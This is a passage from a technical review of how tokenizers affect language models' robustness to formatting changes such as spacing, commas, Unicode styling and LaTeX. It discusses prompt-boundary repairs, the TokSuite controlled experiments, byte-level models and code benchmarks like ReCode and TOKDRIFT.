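A trailing space between words, which users are warned about most, lowered the score by only about three points, while ending the prompt after the indentation lowered it by 32. That large loss was specific to Python, since in Java the same kind of prompt scored 49% without the repair and 50% with it. Even with token alignment, the two white-space cases at the bottom of the table scored five or six points below the shortened prompts.

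The same problem can affect an unaltered benchmark. StarCoder's tokenizer often joins a line break to the spaces that follow it, and the standard prompts ended with a line break. On these prompts, StarCoder solved 7.5% of the Python problems without token alignment and 42.5% with it. For JavaScript, the figures were 27.2% and 44.0%.

Another approach is to train the model on many tokenizations of the same text, which should make it less sensitive to token boundaries if rare token sequences cause the damage. Athiwaratkun and colleagues continued training a model with randomly varied tokenization, a method called subword regularisation. In many of their scenarios, this model scored almost as well without token alignment as an ordinary model did with it. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks during training for the same reason, but did not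 publish a comparison with and without this step.

Varied training doesn't remove the problem completely, as Phan and colleagues show with an artificial language that has only the letters A and B, in which an A follows an A 60% of the time. They trained a model on text in which half the sequences used a token `AA` and half used single letters only. After `B` `A`, the model gave another A a probability of 43%. If an `AA` token had appeared just before the final `A`, the probability was about 0.01%, because that token showed that the sequence used merged pairs. Applying the cover formula to the ambiguous case recovered the true 60% almost exactly.

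Exact methods use the cover formula directly. Phan and colleagues' method finds the covering sequences by working backwards from the end of the prompt. For each place where the last token might begin, it tokenizes everything before that place in the usual way. It then looks up every token that begins with the remaining characters and discards combinations that the tokenizer would never produce. It can then generate text one byte at a time, which takes more memory and more steps than ordinary generation, since most tokens contain several bytes.

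They tested the method on code infilling, in which a model writes the missing middle of a program. In one of the two common prompt formats, a control token separates the code before the gap from the model's output, so the boundary problem doesn't arise. In the other, the model continues directly from the code before the gap, which may stop anywhere. In this second format, the exact method raised the share of HumanEval infilling problems that CodeLlama-7B solved by about 18 points, to 63.9% when the model always chose the most probable byte. Token healing and token alignment, which need less computation, came within about a point of that result.

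ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, arranges the covering sequences in a tree. With BPE, only the last few bytes of a prompt can belong to more than one possible token sequence, so the tree has a long trunk and a few short branches. ByteSampler picks one branch according to its probability and then continues with normal tokens. On random 100-character extracts, the method added an average of only 0.72 tokens of processing to a total of about 24.

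Hayase and colleagues also compared repairs by cutting 100,000 English documents at random points and having OLMo2-1B predict the next character. Without any repair, the model was right 29.5% of the time. Token healing raised this to 71.6%, and backing up by two tokens raised it to 76.3%. Backing up by four tokens did slightly worse, at 75.4%, perhaps because the model often regenerated the removed text in unusual pieces. ByteSampler reached 81.6%.

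On Xu and colleagues' repetition task, token healing raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on code from 5.1% to 94.1%, and ByteSampler raised it to 100%. Neither method changes the model or the text, so the rival explanation can't account for the gains, and token boundaries at the end of a prompt can be enough on their own to make a model fail at copying.

### The same text in different tokens

Most surface changes occur in the middle of a prompt, where the model only has to read the unusual tokens, not continue from them. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can read such tokens. They kept every character of the test questions but replaced the canonical tokenization with another sequence from the same vocabulary. In one version, they picked a sequence at random from all those that cut the text more finely than usual. In the other, they split the text into single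 characters.

They ran three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, reading, common sense and mathematics. The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
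| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages cover a wide range of results. With random tokenization, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 87.3% to 81.2%, and on the reading test DROP it fell by less than a point. On the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, it fell from 72.4% to 55.6%.

The share of its original score that a model keeps can also overstate how well it still performs. When text was split into single characters, OLMo-2 kept 43% of its score on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, but its accuracy was 36.4%, not far above the about 25% expected from guessing.

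All three models kept more of their score on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. Zheng, Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the models write their answers in ordinary tokens even when the question's tokens are unusual, so a longer answer soon adds familiar text to their input.

The results partly support the fragmentation explanation. Scores generally fell as the experimenters cut the text into smaller pieces. But the strongest model's scores fell only slightly, even though its training had included no such sequences.

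Splitting text into smaller tokens can even improve accuracy. Researchers built several tasks where they expected spelling to matter and tested Llama-3.1-8B on them. One task asked the model to choose the correct description of a piece of code from four options, with 4,800 questions in six programming languages. Its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 82.9% when it read the input as single characters. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. However, reading single characters reduced its score on general benchmarks by a fifth, so the best tokenization depends on the task.

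This tolerance is largely absent from base models, which have learned only to continue text. When Zheng, Liu and colleagues gave base models a request split into single characters, the output was barely readable, with words such as "haviin" and "hoome". Fewer than a third of its words were among the 10,000 most common in English. They compared successive training stages of two model families and found that most of the improvement came with supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses.

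They then repeated the tuning on a small Llama model, removing one part of the procedure at a time. With the full procedure, the spelling score (the share of output words on the common-word list) was 0.79. It fell to 0.07 without markers between the request and response, and to 0.18 when the markers stayed but the examples were single passages cut in two instead of requests with responses. The model evidently needs to learn that the question and the answer are separate turns.

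Two further tests suggest why. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B could both read words split into unusual tokens, repeating them correctly 90.8% and 92.0% of the time. But when shown a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens, they picked out the misspelled one only 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both versions seem to process unusual tokens as typing errors. The base model continues the text in the same style and produces more errors, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently even when a request is badly written.

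Xu and colleagues point out that reading unusual tokens and generating them are different abilities, which also reconciles the two sets of results. When a prompt ends at a bad token boundary, the correct continuation is an unusual token sequence that the model has learned not to write, whereas the model only has to read such a sequence when it appears in the middle of a chat prompt. A base model used for code completion is exposed to both problems, so drops measured on base models may not carry over to chat models.

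### Digit grouping and separators

Numbers are an exception to this tolerance. Grouping digits from the left can put the groups of a sum and its answer out of step. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, illustrate this with an addition:

| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | `830` `208` `0` | `8` `,` `302` `,` `080` |
| Second number | `352` `945` `6` | `3` `,` `529` `,` `456` |
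| Sum | `118` `315` `36` | `11` `,` `831` `,` `536` |

Without commas, the first token of each number being added covers the millions through the ten-thousands. The answer has one more digit, so its first token covers the ten-millions through the hundred-thousands. With commas, each group of digits covers the same place values in all three numbers.

Singh and Strouse gave OpenAI's models 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight solved examples. Adding commas to the numbers raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4 (both March 2023 versions). These gains are too large to be due to chance, even with only 90 problems.

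Commas change the characters as well as the token boundaries, but the improvement probably doesn't come from numbers with commas being more common in training text. GPT-3.5 did about as well when a space, full stop, dollar sign or hash sign replaced the comma, and few people write numbers like 8#302#080. Extra computation from the added tokens probably doesn't explain it either. Separators that preserved the grouping from the left, as in 830,208,0, added just as many tokens but didn't help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs.

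The errors occurred where misaligned groups of digits would cause them. In a larger set of 1,300 problems without commas, GPT-3.5 solved about 94% of those whose answer had as many digits as one of the numbers added, but only 8% of those whose answer was longer than both. In nearly all its wrong answers to these longer sums, the first three digits, which form the first token, were correct and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries had no clear effect, although more carries make addition harder for people.

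GPT-3.5 could also correct the grouping itself. When the solved examples showed it how to copy each problem with commas before adding, it did nearly as well as when the problems already had commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped much less.

The effect was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume was a smaller model. They conclude that larger models are better at overcoming poor grouping, but that scale had not yet eliminated the effect.

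*Broken Tokens?* later tested this more cleanly by choosing the tokens directly instead of using separators. Grouping the digits into tokens from the right instead of from the left, without changing any characters, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers.

Removing the commas from 8,302,080 is harmless to a human reader, but it can make addition much harder for a model whose tokenizer groups digits from the left. Tokenizers that split every number into single digits have no groups to misalign, so commas could affect their models only in some other way.

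### How much boundaries can explain

Random tokenization is much more disruptive than most surface changes because it can split words differently throughout the prompt, whereas an extra space usually affects only the tokens next to it. Yet it lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score by less than 7% on average. If token boundaries were the only cause of damage, a few extra spaces in the middle of a prompt should lower such a model's score by much less than that. A drop of 20% or 30% after such an edit needs another explanation. The prompt may end inside a token, the edit may have regrouped digits or changed the meaning, the characters may form a rare pattern, or the drop may be noise.

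This argument is weaker for models like OLMo-2-7B, which lost 27% of its score with random tokenization, and weaker still for base models. It also applies only to average scores. *Broken Tokens?* doesn't report how often individual answers changed, so many may have changed even where the average hardly moved.

The experiment also only cut ordinary words into smaller pieces, so it didn't test formatting changes that produce a longer, rare token, as when a space before `}$` gives `␣}$`. Such a token may appear too rarely in training for the model to learn a useful vector for it.

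Byte-level models offer a direct test of whether altered text hurts performance even without a tokenizer. The ReCode scores that Zheng and colleagues report in *Proxy Compression* work out to a robust drop of 55% for the model with a tokenizer and 29% for the byte-level model. Since the byte-level model has no tokenizer, the altered text itself must cause some of the damage.

The gap between 55% and 29% does not isolate the tokenizer's effect, because some of the changes involved rewording and the two models trained on different amounts of text. Each trained on 100 billion symbols, but a symbol was one byte for the byte-level model and a token averaging 3.7 bytes for the other, which therefore trained on nearly four times as much code.

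## Training the same model with different tokenizers

Two finished models usually differ in training text, size and design as well as tokenizer, so comparing them doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Researchers can remove most of these differences by training several models in the same way and changing only the tokenizer. This is expensive, so most such experiments use small models.

### The TokSuite models and questions

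Altıntaş and colleagues presented TokSuite at ICML in 2026. Their fourteen models each have about one billion parameters, excluding the embedding table. All have the same architecture and started from the same random initial weights, and any token shared by two vocabularies started with the same vector in both models. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

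The models still differed in how much text they were trained on, because the same number of tokens covers more text when the tokens are longer. The model with the byte-level ByT5 tokenizer was trained on 100 GB of text and the one with XGLM's tokenizer on 477 GB.

The test has 4,941 items, built from short multiple-choice questions such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers wrote the altered versions. The test program calculates the probability a model assigns to each option, adjusts for the option's length in bytes, and selects the most probable one. Because the models don't write answers, random sampling and unreadable answers can't cause a drop. The selection effect remains, because the researchers kept only questions that more than 70% of the models answered correctly in their original form.

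The table shows each model's accuracy on the unaltered questions and its relative drop in three categories. The last column averages the drop across eleven categories. The other eight cover misspellings, added accents, foreign keyboards and similar changes, many of which alter the words themselves.

| Tokenizer | Accuracy, unaltered | Drop, LaTeX | Drop, STEM notation | Drop, styled Unicode | Average drop, all categories |
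|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 76% | 21% | 10% | 51% | 17% |
| XGLM | 86% | 29% | 29% | 11% | 22% |
| BLOOM | 83% | 24% | 11% | 57% | 22% |
| ByT5 | 80% | 17% | 29% | 53% | 22% |
| Comma | 84% | 23% | 29% | 61% | 22% |
| mBERT | 83% | 14% | 22% | 61% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 24% | 33% | 55% | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 84% | 24% | 35% | 53% | 25% |
| Phi-3 | 86% | 24% | 22% | 55% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 | 86% | 22% | 36% | 57% | 26% |
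| Qwen-3 | 88% | 26% | 29% | 57% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2 | 87% | 17% | 30% | 59% | 26% |
| Aya | 84% | 21% | 38% | 58% | 26% |
| Tekken | 85% | 27% | 43% | 54% | 27% |
| Average | 84% | 22% | 28% | 53% | 24% |

The STEM category includes molecules drawn with keyboard characters and chemical names written out in full. Much of it therefore involves more than a surface change.

The Unicode drop is close to the largest possible. On average, the models answered 95% of the unaltered English questions correctly, so falling to the 25% expected from guessing would be a relative drop of 74%.

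### Normalisation, lowercase tokens and bytes

XGLM, TokenMonster and ByT5 use the least conventional tokenizers in the collection, and each handles some formatting changes better than the other models do. The next table gives their relative drops in accuracy for individual changes to English questions. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Change | Average of 14 | XGLM | TokenMonster | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
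| Lowercase | 7% | 11% | 1% | 6% |
| Capitals | 14% | 32% | −3% | 6% |
| Look-alike letters from other scripts | 11% | 3% | 9% | 6% |
| Spaces removed | 17% | 13% | 13% | 18% |
| Full-width letters | 57% | 7% | 62% | 54% |
| Superscript and subscript letters | 62% | 8% | 70% | 66% |
| Letters in circles or brackets | 67% | 19% | 72% | 73% |
| Accents added to letters | 60% | 63% | 60% | 61% |
| Spaced-out text | 64% | 61% | 66% | 69% |
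| Upside-down text | 60% | 87% | 47% | 73% |

XGLM's performance barely drops on full-width or superscript letters because its tokenizer applies NFKC, which converts them to plain letters before they reach the model. The drop is larger for enclosed letters, probably because NFKC turns a single character that shows a letter in brackets into three characters, the letter and two brackets. The main Unicode category seems to consist mostly of styles that NFKC can undo. XGLM had no such advantage with added accents or upside-down text, which NFKC does not undo.

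This protection also means the model can't tell m² from m2 or write the superscript. That may explain XGLM's 27% drop on technical questions rewritten with Unicode characters, the largest drop among the fourteen models. But XGLM also had the largest drop on LaTeX, which NFKC doesn't affect.

Developers could get the same protection without retraining by applying NFKC to any input that contains no formulas.

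TokenMonster has only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English text, yet its average drop was the smallest. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute this to consistency. TokenMonster converts capitals to lowercase and uses the same token for a word with or without a leading space, so the model receives fewer versions of each word. Unlike most tokenizers, it also looks ahead in the text before choosing a token.

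But the model with TokenMonster's tokenizer also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions, so its small drop doesn't mean it answered more of the altered ones correctly. Multiplying each model's average accuracy by the share it kept gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on altered questions, which is 63% for TokenMonster, 65% for Qwen-3 and 67% for XGLM.

ByT5 has no learned tokens to break up. It did better than average on LaTeX and on changes of case, although it had trained on the least text. It did no better than average on styled Unicode. A circled letter takes three or four bytes instead of one, and the model had presumably seen few words spelled that way. Spaced-out text contains only ordinary letters and spaces, yet ByT5 still lost 69% of its accuracy on it, slightly more than the average model. Unfamiliar patterns of characters can evidently reduce accuracy as much as unfamiliar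 tokens can.

### The cubic metre question

The four spellings of `m^3` come from a TokSuite question about what the unit measures. All fourteen models chose "volume" when the question used `m^3`. Eight did with `$m^3$`, and only two, TokenMonster and Qwen-3, did with `$m^{3}$`. The same two were still right when spaces were added inside the braces.

In this case, six models failed when the dollar signs appeared and six more when the braces did, but the spaces changed no model's answer from right to wrong. For mBERT and XGLM, the spaces could not have made a difference, because their tokenizers produce the same tokens with and without them. These results don't support the conclusion Altıntaş and colleagues draw from the case, that "trivial whitespace differences in technical notation can cause catastrophic performance degradation".

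Where the tokenizers split the formula doesn't explain which models failed, either. According to the paper's lists, the Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2 tokenizers split all four spellings in the same places. But the model trained with Qwen-3's tokenizer answered correctly every time, while the one trained with Llama-3.2's had failed by the time the braces appeared.

A drawing of a methane molecule gave a similar result. Only the Llama-3.2 and GPT-2 models recognised it, although all fourteen recognised the formula CH4. GPT-2's tokenizer cut the drawing's middle line, `H-C-H`, into four pieces. XGLM's tokenizer cut it in the same way, and GPT-4o's kept it whole, but both of their models failed. (XGLM's tokenizer also removed the spaces that aligned the drawing.)

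Each of these cases is a single question, and a small shift in probabilities can change which option a model ranks first. These examples show how a model can fail, but not how often formatting causes failures.

### How far the tokenizer explains the drops

Altıntaş and colleagues argue that the tokenizer affects robustness more than model size, training time or training data does. Their extra experiments make it possible to test this claim. Several of the models they trained or tested use Llama-3.2's tokenizer, so differences in robustness among them must have another cause.

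| Model with Llama-3.2's tokenizer | Drop, LaTeX | Drop, STEM notation | Drop, styled Unicode | Average drop, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite, 300 million parameters | 30% | 24% | 57% | 26% |
| TokSuite, 1 billion, original run | 13–19% | 29–30% | 59–60% | 26% |
| TokSuite, 1 billion, second starting point | 9% | 26% | 58% | 24% |
| TokSuite, 1 billion, third starting point | 19% | 37% | 59% | 27% |
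| TokSuite, 7 billion | 17% | 26% | 60% | 22% |
| Meta's Llama-3.2-1B | 14% | 42% | 59% | 21% |
| Meta's Llama-3.2-3B | 2% | 18% | 53% | 17% |
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 23% | 47% | 19% |

The three TokSuite model sizes are the main evidence for the claim. Accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 78% for the smallest model to 93% for the largest, but the average drop on altered questions fell only from 26% to 22%. Most of that improvement was on typing errors and similar noise, and the drop on Unicode changes didn't shrink.

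On LaTeX, however, models with this one tokenizer had drops of 2% to 30%, a wider range than the 14% to 29% across all fourteen tokenizers. Even for the original one-billion-parameter model, the paper reports a LaTeX drop of 17% in its main results, 19% in the comparison of sizes and 13% in the comparison of starting points.

Random variation between training runs could explain most of the differences between tokenizers on LaTeX. The three runs from different random starting points had drops of 9%, 13% and 19%, although they used the same text in the same order. If all fourteen training runs varied that much and the tokenizers made no difference, the best and worst models would be about 17 points apart on average, and the observed gap was 15 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, but the ranking of tokenizers on LaTeX is unreliable.

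The paper reports p-values below 0.0001 for several of these differences, including one of about 6 points between Llama-3.2 and Comma on LaTeX. Each test compares two trained models, so it can't show whether the difference would remain if both were retrained.

Two differences are clearly larger than this variation. XGLM's drop on styled Unicode was 40 points smaller than any other model's, while the three runs stayed within 2 points of one another in that category. TokenMonster's average across all categories was 5 points better than the next model's. The other thirteen models averaged between 22% and 27%, a range about as wide as would be expected from chance alone.

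In a second experiment, Altıntaş and colleagues controlled for the unequal amounts of training text by retraining the Llama-3.2, Gemma-2, Comma and Qwen-3 models on identical text. This increased Comma's training data from 100 billion tokens to about 170 billion. The average drops were 23%, 24%, 24% and 25%, respectively. The researchers take the similarity to the original results as evidence that the amount of text doesn't determine robustness, and Comma did not improve with 70% more tokens. But the average drops also became almost the same for all four tokenizers. Drops in individual categories changed a good deal, with the STEM drop rising from 36% to 51% for Gemma-2 and from 29% to 48% for Qwen-3.

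The strongest evidence against the claim comes from twenty previously released models, whose average drop was 9% on LaTeX and 12% on STEM notation, less than half the figures for the TokSuite models. For Qwen's tokenizer, the LaTeX drop was 26% in the TokSuite model and about zero in Qwen3-8B-Base. The released models were trained for much longer and on more varied text. Gemma-2-2B, for example, was trained on two trillion tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that more varied training data probably explains the smaller drops.

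Model size probably matters less than training here, since Qwen3-0.6B-Base is smaller than the main TokSuite models but had a LaTeX drop of only 4%. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. It reduced the LaTeX drop in three pairs of models from the Gemma and Llama families, but in Llama-3.2-3B the drop rose from 2% to 18%.

Styled Unicode remained difficult, with an average drop of 46%. The smallest drops apart from XGLM's were 30% for Qwen3-8B-Base and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. None of these models is a frontier system as of late 2026, so the figures don't measure how well current frontier models handle such text.

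The tokenizer therefore seems decisive for styled Unicode, where the drop depends on whether normalisation restores the plain text. For LaTeX, ordinary training can remove nearly all of the drop even if the tokenizer stays the same. TokSuite can't show whether the tokenizer is decisive for mathematics and code. It has only 64 technical base questions, and it leaves out code tasks because models of this size performed too inconsistently on them.

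### Converting a trained model to bytes

If tokenizers cause part of the damage, removing the tokenizer from a trained model might help. Altıntaş and colleagues tried this on their Gemma-2 model with Phan and colleagues' exact byte-level method, which calculates byte probabilities from a token-based model without retraining it.

| | Gemma-2 model | With exact byte-level method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaltered | 86% | 65% |
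| Drop, LaTeX | 22% | 13% |
| Drop, STEM notation | 37% | 15% |
| Drop, styled Unicode | 57% | 35% |
| Average drop, all categories | 26% | 17% |

The drops shrank, but accuracy on unaltered questions fell by 21 points. By the same rough calculation as before, the converted model would answer about 54% of altered questions correctly, compared with 64% for the ordinary one. Styled Unicode may be an exception, since the estimate there is 51% for the converted model and 42% for the ordinary one when calculated from each model's accuracy on English questions.

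The loss on unaltered questions is surprising because the method leaves the probability of a complete text unchanged. A possible reason is that it treats each answer as an unfinished text, so the probability of "7" also includes that of "70", which could favour short answers. The method also took several hours for 40 questions that normally take a few minutes.

Other models work on bytes but learn to group them into longer units. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) is trained this way from the start, while Bolmo is converted from an existing token-based model through further training. *Bolmo* (2025) reports that the converted models match or surpass leading token-based models at one billion and seven billion parameters.

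Neither BLT-1B nor Bolmo showed the broad robustness the TokSuite researchers had hoped for. BLT-1B lost 21% of its accuracy on average, the same as Meta's token-based Llama-3.2-1B, and 61% on styled Unicode. Bolmo was tested only in English. Its one-billion-parameter version lost 23% to typing errors and similar noise, more than any of the fourteen TokSuite models. The seven-billion-parameter version lost less than the smaller one on noise (11% against 23%) and LaTeX (4% against 13%), but more on styled Unicode (41% against 28%) and on average (16% against 13%).

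Some of Bolmo's results are hard to interpret because its starting accuracy was low. The smaller version answered 41% to 43% of the technical questions correctly, and its accuracy on STEM notation rose after the changes, which appears as a drop of −22%. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that learned groups of bytes are a kind of tokenization, with similar weaknesses. The comparison can't confirm their suggestion, because these models and the token-based ones also differ in design and training text.

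### Code models that read tokens, bytes or both

Code is a better test of spacing than TokSuite's questions. In *Proxy Compression*, Zheng and colleagues trained code models of the same design on tokens, bytes, or a mixture. They trained each model on 100 billion symbols of Python code, where a symbol is a token, a byte or a unit of compressed text.

The mixed approach is meant to combine the efficiency of tokens with the robustness of bytes. The model is trained on 90% of the files in a compressed form, called a proxy, and 10% as raw bytes, with markers showing which form each file is in. In one version the proxy is ordinary tokens, and in another it is the output of a small neural compressor. After training, the model reads and writes only bytes.

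They tested versions with seven billion parameters on ReCode's altered HumanEval problems.

| Model | Ordinary pass rate | Robust pass rate | Robust drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 32.9% | 14.9% | 55% |
| Bytes only | 26.2% | 18.7% | 29% |
| Mixture with tokens | 32.9% | 19.1% | 42% |
| Mixture with neural compressor | 30.5% | 19.8% | 35% |

The models differed most on formatting, one of ReCode's four families of changes. Changes to white space and indentation barely lowered the performance of the byte-level and mixed models, but the token-based model did much worse. Rewriting the syntax caused large drops in every model.

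The mixed models help address a problem in the original comparison, where the token-based model was trained on nearly four times as much code as the byte-level one. The mixture with tokens was trained on almost three times as much code as the byte-level model and matched the token-based model's ordinary pass rate. It still solved more problems robustly than the token-based model, so the amount of code and the starting accuracy can't explain the whole difference. However, the advantage is modest, at about seven of the 164 problems, and each model was trained only once.

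The researchers also tested how white space at the end of a prompt affects the models. They removed any existing white space and added one of eight harmless endings. The token-based model solved 34% of the problems with nothing added, 3% with a line break, and none with two line breaks. With a line break and three spaces, it solved 34% again. Across all the endings, the byte-level model solved between 26% and 28%, and the mixture with tokens between 31% and 34%.

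This is the prompt boundary problem again, and the recovery with three spaces fits that explanation. The next line of a Python function normally starts with four spaces, and many tokenizers attach the last of them to the word that follows. A prompt that stops after three spaces therefore probably ends where the tokenizer would normally split the text, while one that stops after the line break ends inside a longer white-space token. Some of the gap on ReCode could have the same cause, if the formatting changes altered how the prompts ended.

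Zheng and colleagues suggest that the neural compressor may also teach the model to ignore superficial differences, because it often gives the same compressed form to pieces of code that differ only in their last few characters. In the largest such group, 61 pieces of code shared one form, and nearly all differed only in trailing white space and indentation. Giving them the same form resembles normalisation, but the information is lost only in the training examples, and the model still receives every space when it is used.

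### What byte-level models cost

In the same study, byte-level models with seven billion parameters or more performed worse than token-based models given the same amount of computation, and making them larger didn't close the gap. Among the largest models, with 14 billion parameters, the byte-level model solved 24.4% of problems on HumanEval-Plus, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests. The token-based model solved 29.3%, and the mixed models solved 29.9% and 30.5%.

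The mixed approach works only with a large model. With 0.5 billion parameters, the mixed models solved 12.2% and 13.4% of the problems, fewer than the token-based model (17.7%) or the byte-level one (15.9%). Larger models are apparently better at applying what they learned from compressed code to raw bytes.

On nine benchmarks of ordinary language, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 51.5% with tokens, 50.3% with the mixture and 48.2% with bytes. Switching to bytes only at the end of training worked much less well. When Zheng and colleagues gave a token-trained model 5,000 more steps on raw bytes, it scored 40.7% when reading bytes, and its score when reading tokens fell to 37.2%.

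These scores come from unaltered questions, so they measure how much performance a developer would give up for robustness. The loss seems small with the mixed approach, but training has to include raw bytes from early on.

### Other controlled comparisons

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) used stricter controls than TokSuite by training each model on the same text with about the same computation per byte. It introduced H-Net, a byte-level model that learns where to divide text. The byte-level models were more robust to altered text than the token-based one on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage.

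Later studies with the same kind of test add little because their scores are so low. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), an H-Net with 680 million parameters scored 30.0% when extra spaces were added and 27.5% when letters were randomly capitalised. Guessing would score 25%. The model scored well above that only on text in capitals, at 37.7%. The token-based models scored lower, but the H-Net's scores were mostly too close to chance to allow a large difference.

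*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports an average of 29.00% for a new byte-based design and 27.73% for an ordinary Transformer. Both averages include the unaltered test, and some of the alterations, such as deleting or repeating letters, go beyond formatting.

Some experiments change a single tokenizer setting instead of removing the tokenizer. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 25 such pairs of models using bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Compared with the GPT-4o pattern, splitting only at white space raised the average over 31 languages by 0.0049, and making every punctuation mark a separate piece raised it by 0.0048. These were the two largest effects among five pattern changes. The tokenizer's training text mattered more, and restricting it to English had the largest effect of all 25 changes.

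Such small effects on prediction don't rule out larger ones on particular tasks. Meister trained models that differed only in their tokenizers and found that general statistical measures of the tokens predicted how well a model would predict text, while measures of how the tokenizer handled digits and line breaks were related to the model's accuracy on tasks. The models read unaltered text, so these results don't directly measure robustness to formatting changes.

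*LiteToken* (2026) instead modified the tokenizers of already trained models. BPE often creates a token only as a step towards a longer one, as with `es` on the way to `est`. The shorter token then seldom appears alone, so the model has little chance to learn it. A misspelling or an unusual symbol can make the tokenizer produce such a token, for example by splitting `.assembly` into `.as` and `sembly`.

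The researchers built a test in which each altered sentence targeted one of these tokens. Scores on questions about the sentences fell by 1.78% for Qwen-3-8B and 0.98% for Qwen-3-32B. Removing the leftover tokens from the vocabulary cut these drops by more than half, to 0.82% and 0.29%. Even before the removal, the drops were small in these well-trained models, although the test targeted tokens they had barely learned.

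## Tests that reformat code

Code suits formatting tests well because a parser can confirm that an edit left a program's structure unchanged, and unit tests, which run a function on sample inputs, can check whether a model's answer works. Researchers can therefore reformat the code in prompts to already trained models and count the failures. But reformatting changes both the characters and the tokens, so these tests measure the effect better than they explain it.

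### ReCode's format changes

Wang and colleagues presented ReCode in 2022 as the first comprehensive robustness benchmark for code generation. It contains more than 30 kinds of change to docstrings, function names, syntax and format. To have code to reformat, they added the first half of a correct solution to each prompt, and the model had to write the rest. They tested six versions of CodeGen, two of InCoder, and GPT-J. These models date from 2021 and 2022, have 1 to 16 billion parameters, and only continue text.

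The six format changes had very different effects on accuracy. The table shows the average change across the nine models, in percentage points. MBPP, like HumanEval, consists of short Python problems.

| Format change | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Indentation switched between spaces and tabs | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Longest line split in two | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Blank line between docstring and code | −0.8 | −1.9 |
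| Docstring rewritten as comment lines | −5.6 | −3.1 |
| Blank line at the end of the prompt | −3.3 | −7.1 |
| Blank lines at random places (must solve all five versions) | −8.3 | −11.5 |

Switching to tabs changes every indented line but hardly affected accuracy. A single blank line could lower accuracy much more, depending on where it was. The six-billion-parameter CodeGen model specialised in Python solved 53.5% of the MBPP problems with the original prompts, 51.8% with a blank line added after the docstring, and 37.9% with one added at the end of the prompt. The larger drop at the end of the prompt is consistent with the prompt boundary problem.

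A blank line may also signal the end of a block of code. In one failure that Wang and colleagues show, a function has to square some entries of a list, cube others and leave the rest unchanged. When the prompt ended with a blank line, the largest CodeGen model wrote the branch for cubing but left out the one for the unchanged entries.

ReCode's combined score for the format family is much stricter than the scores in the table's individual rows, because a model has to solve a problem in every version. On this measure, the largest Python-specialised CodeGen model fell from 54.9% to 35.4% on HumanEval. The average robust drop across the nine models was 43% on HumanEval and 46% on MBPP. Most of this drop must come from changes to blank lines and comment style, since the other format changes had so little effect. Changes to syntax, such as inserting a loop that never runs, caused average robust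 drops of 73% on HumanEval and 93% on MBPP.

### TOKDRIFT's spacing and casing rules

Three years later, Li and colleagues tested newer models in TOKDRIFT. They applied one formatting rule at a time, everywhere it fitted in a program. Six rules change the casing of names, and the other eighteen add spaces. Sixteen of the spacing rules cover the most frequent pairs of neighbouring symbols in the test programs, and the other two are broader.

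The eight benchmarks contain 1,546 items, 774 with Java code in the prompt and 772 with Python. In some, the model fixes a bug or translates a program between the two languages. In others, it describes a program in words and then rebuilds working code from its own description. The nine models are small, medium and large instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, all run with greedy decoding.

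The broadest spacing rule adds a space after every symbol, such as an operator or bracket, that comes directly before a name or another symbol. It turns `list.get(i);` into `list. get( i) ;`. The table shows how this affects accuracy for the Java programs.

| Model | Original | Spaces added | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 32.04% | 25.97% | −6.07 |
| Llama-3 8B | 43.15% | 34.88% | −8.27 |
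| Llama-3 70B | 57.24% | 56.85% | −0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 33.59% | 34.11% | +0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57.36% | 56.07% | −1.29 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 70.41% | 70.28% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 38.50% | 33.98% | −4.52 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 58.01% | 53.10% | −4.91 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 57.36% | 56.33% | −1.03 |
| Average | 49.74% | 46.84% | −2.90 |

Llama-3 8B had the largest loss in the study, a net 64 of the 774 items. A loss of that size would be statistically significant under McNemar's test regardless of how many results changed in each direction. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the most accurate model, had a net loss of one item.

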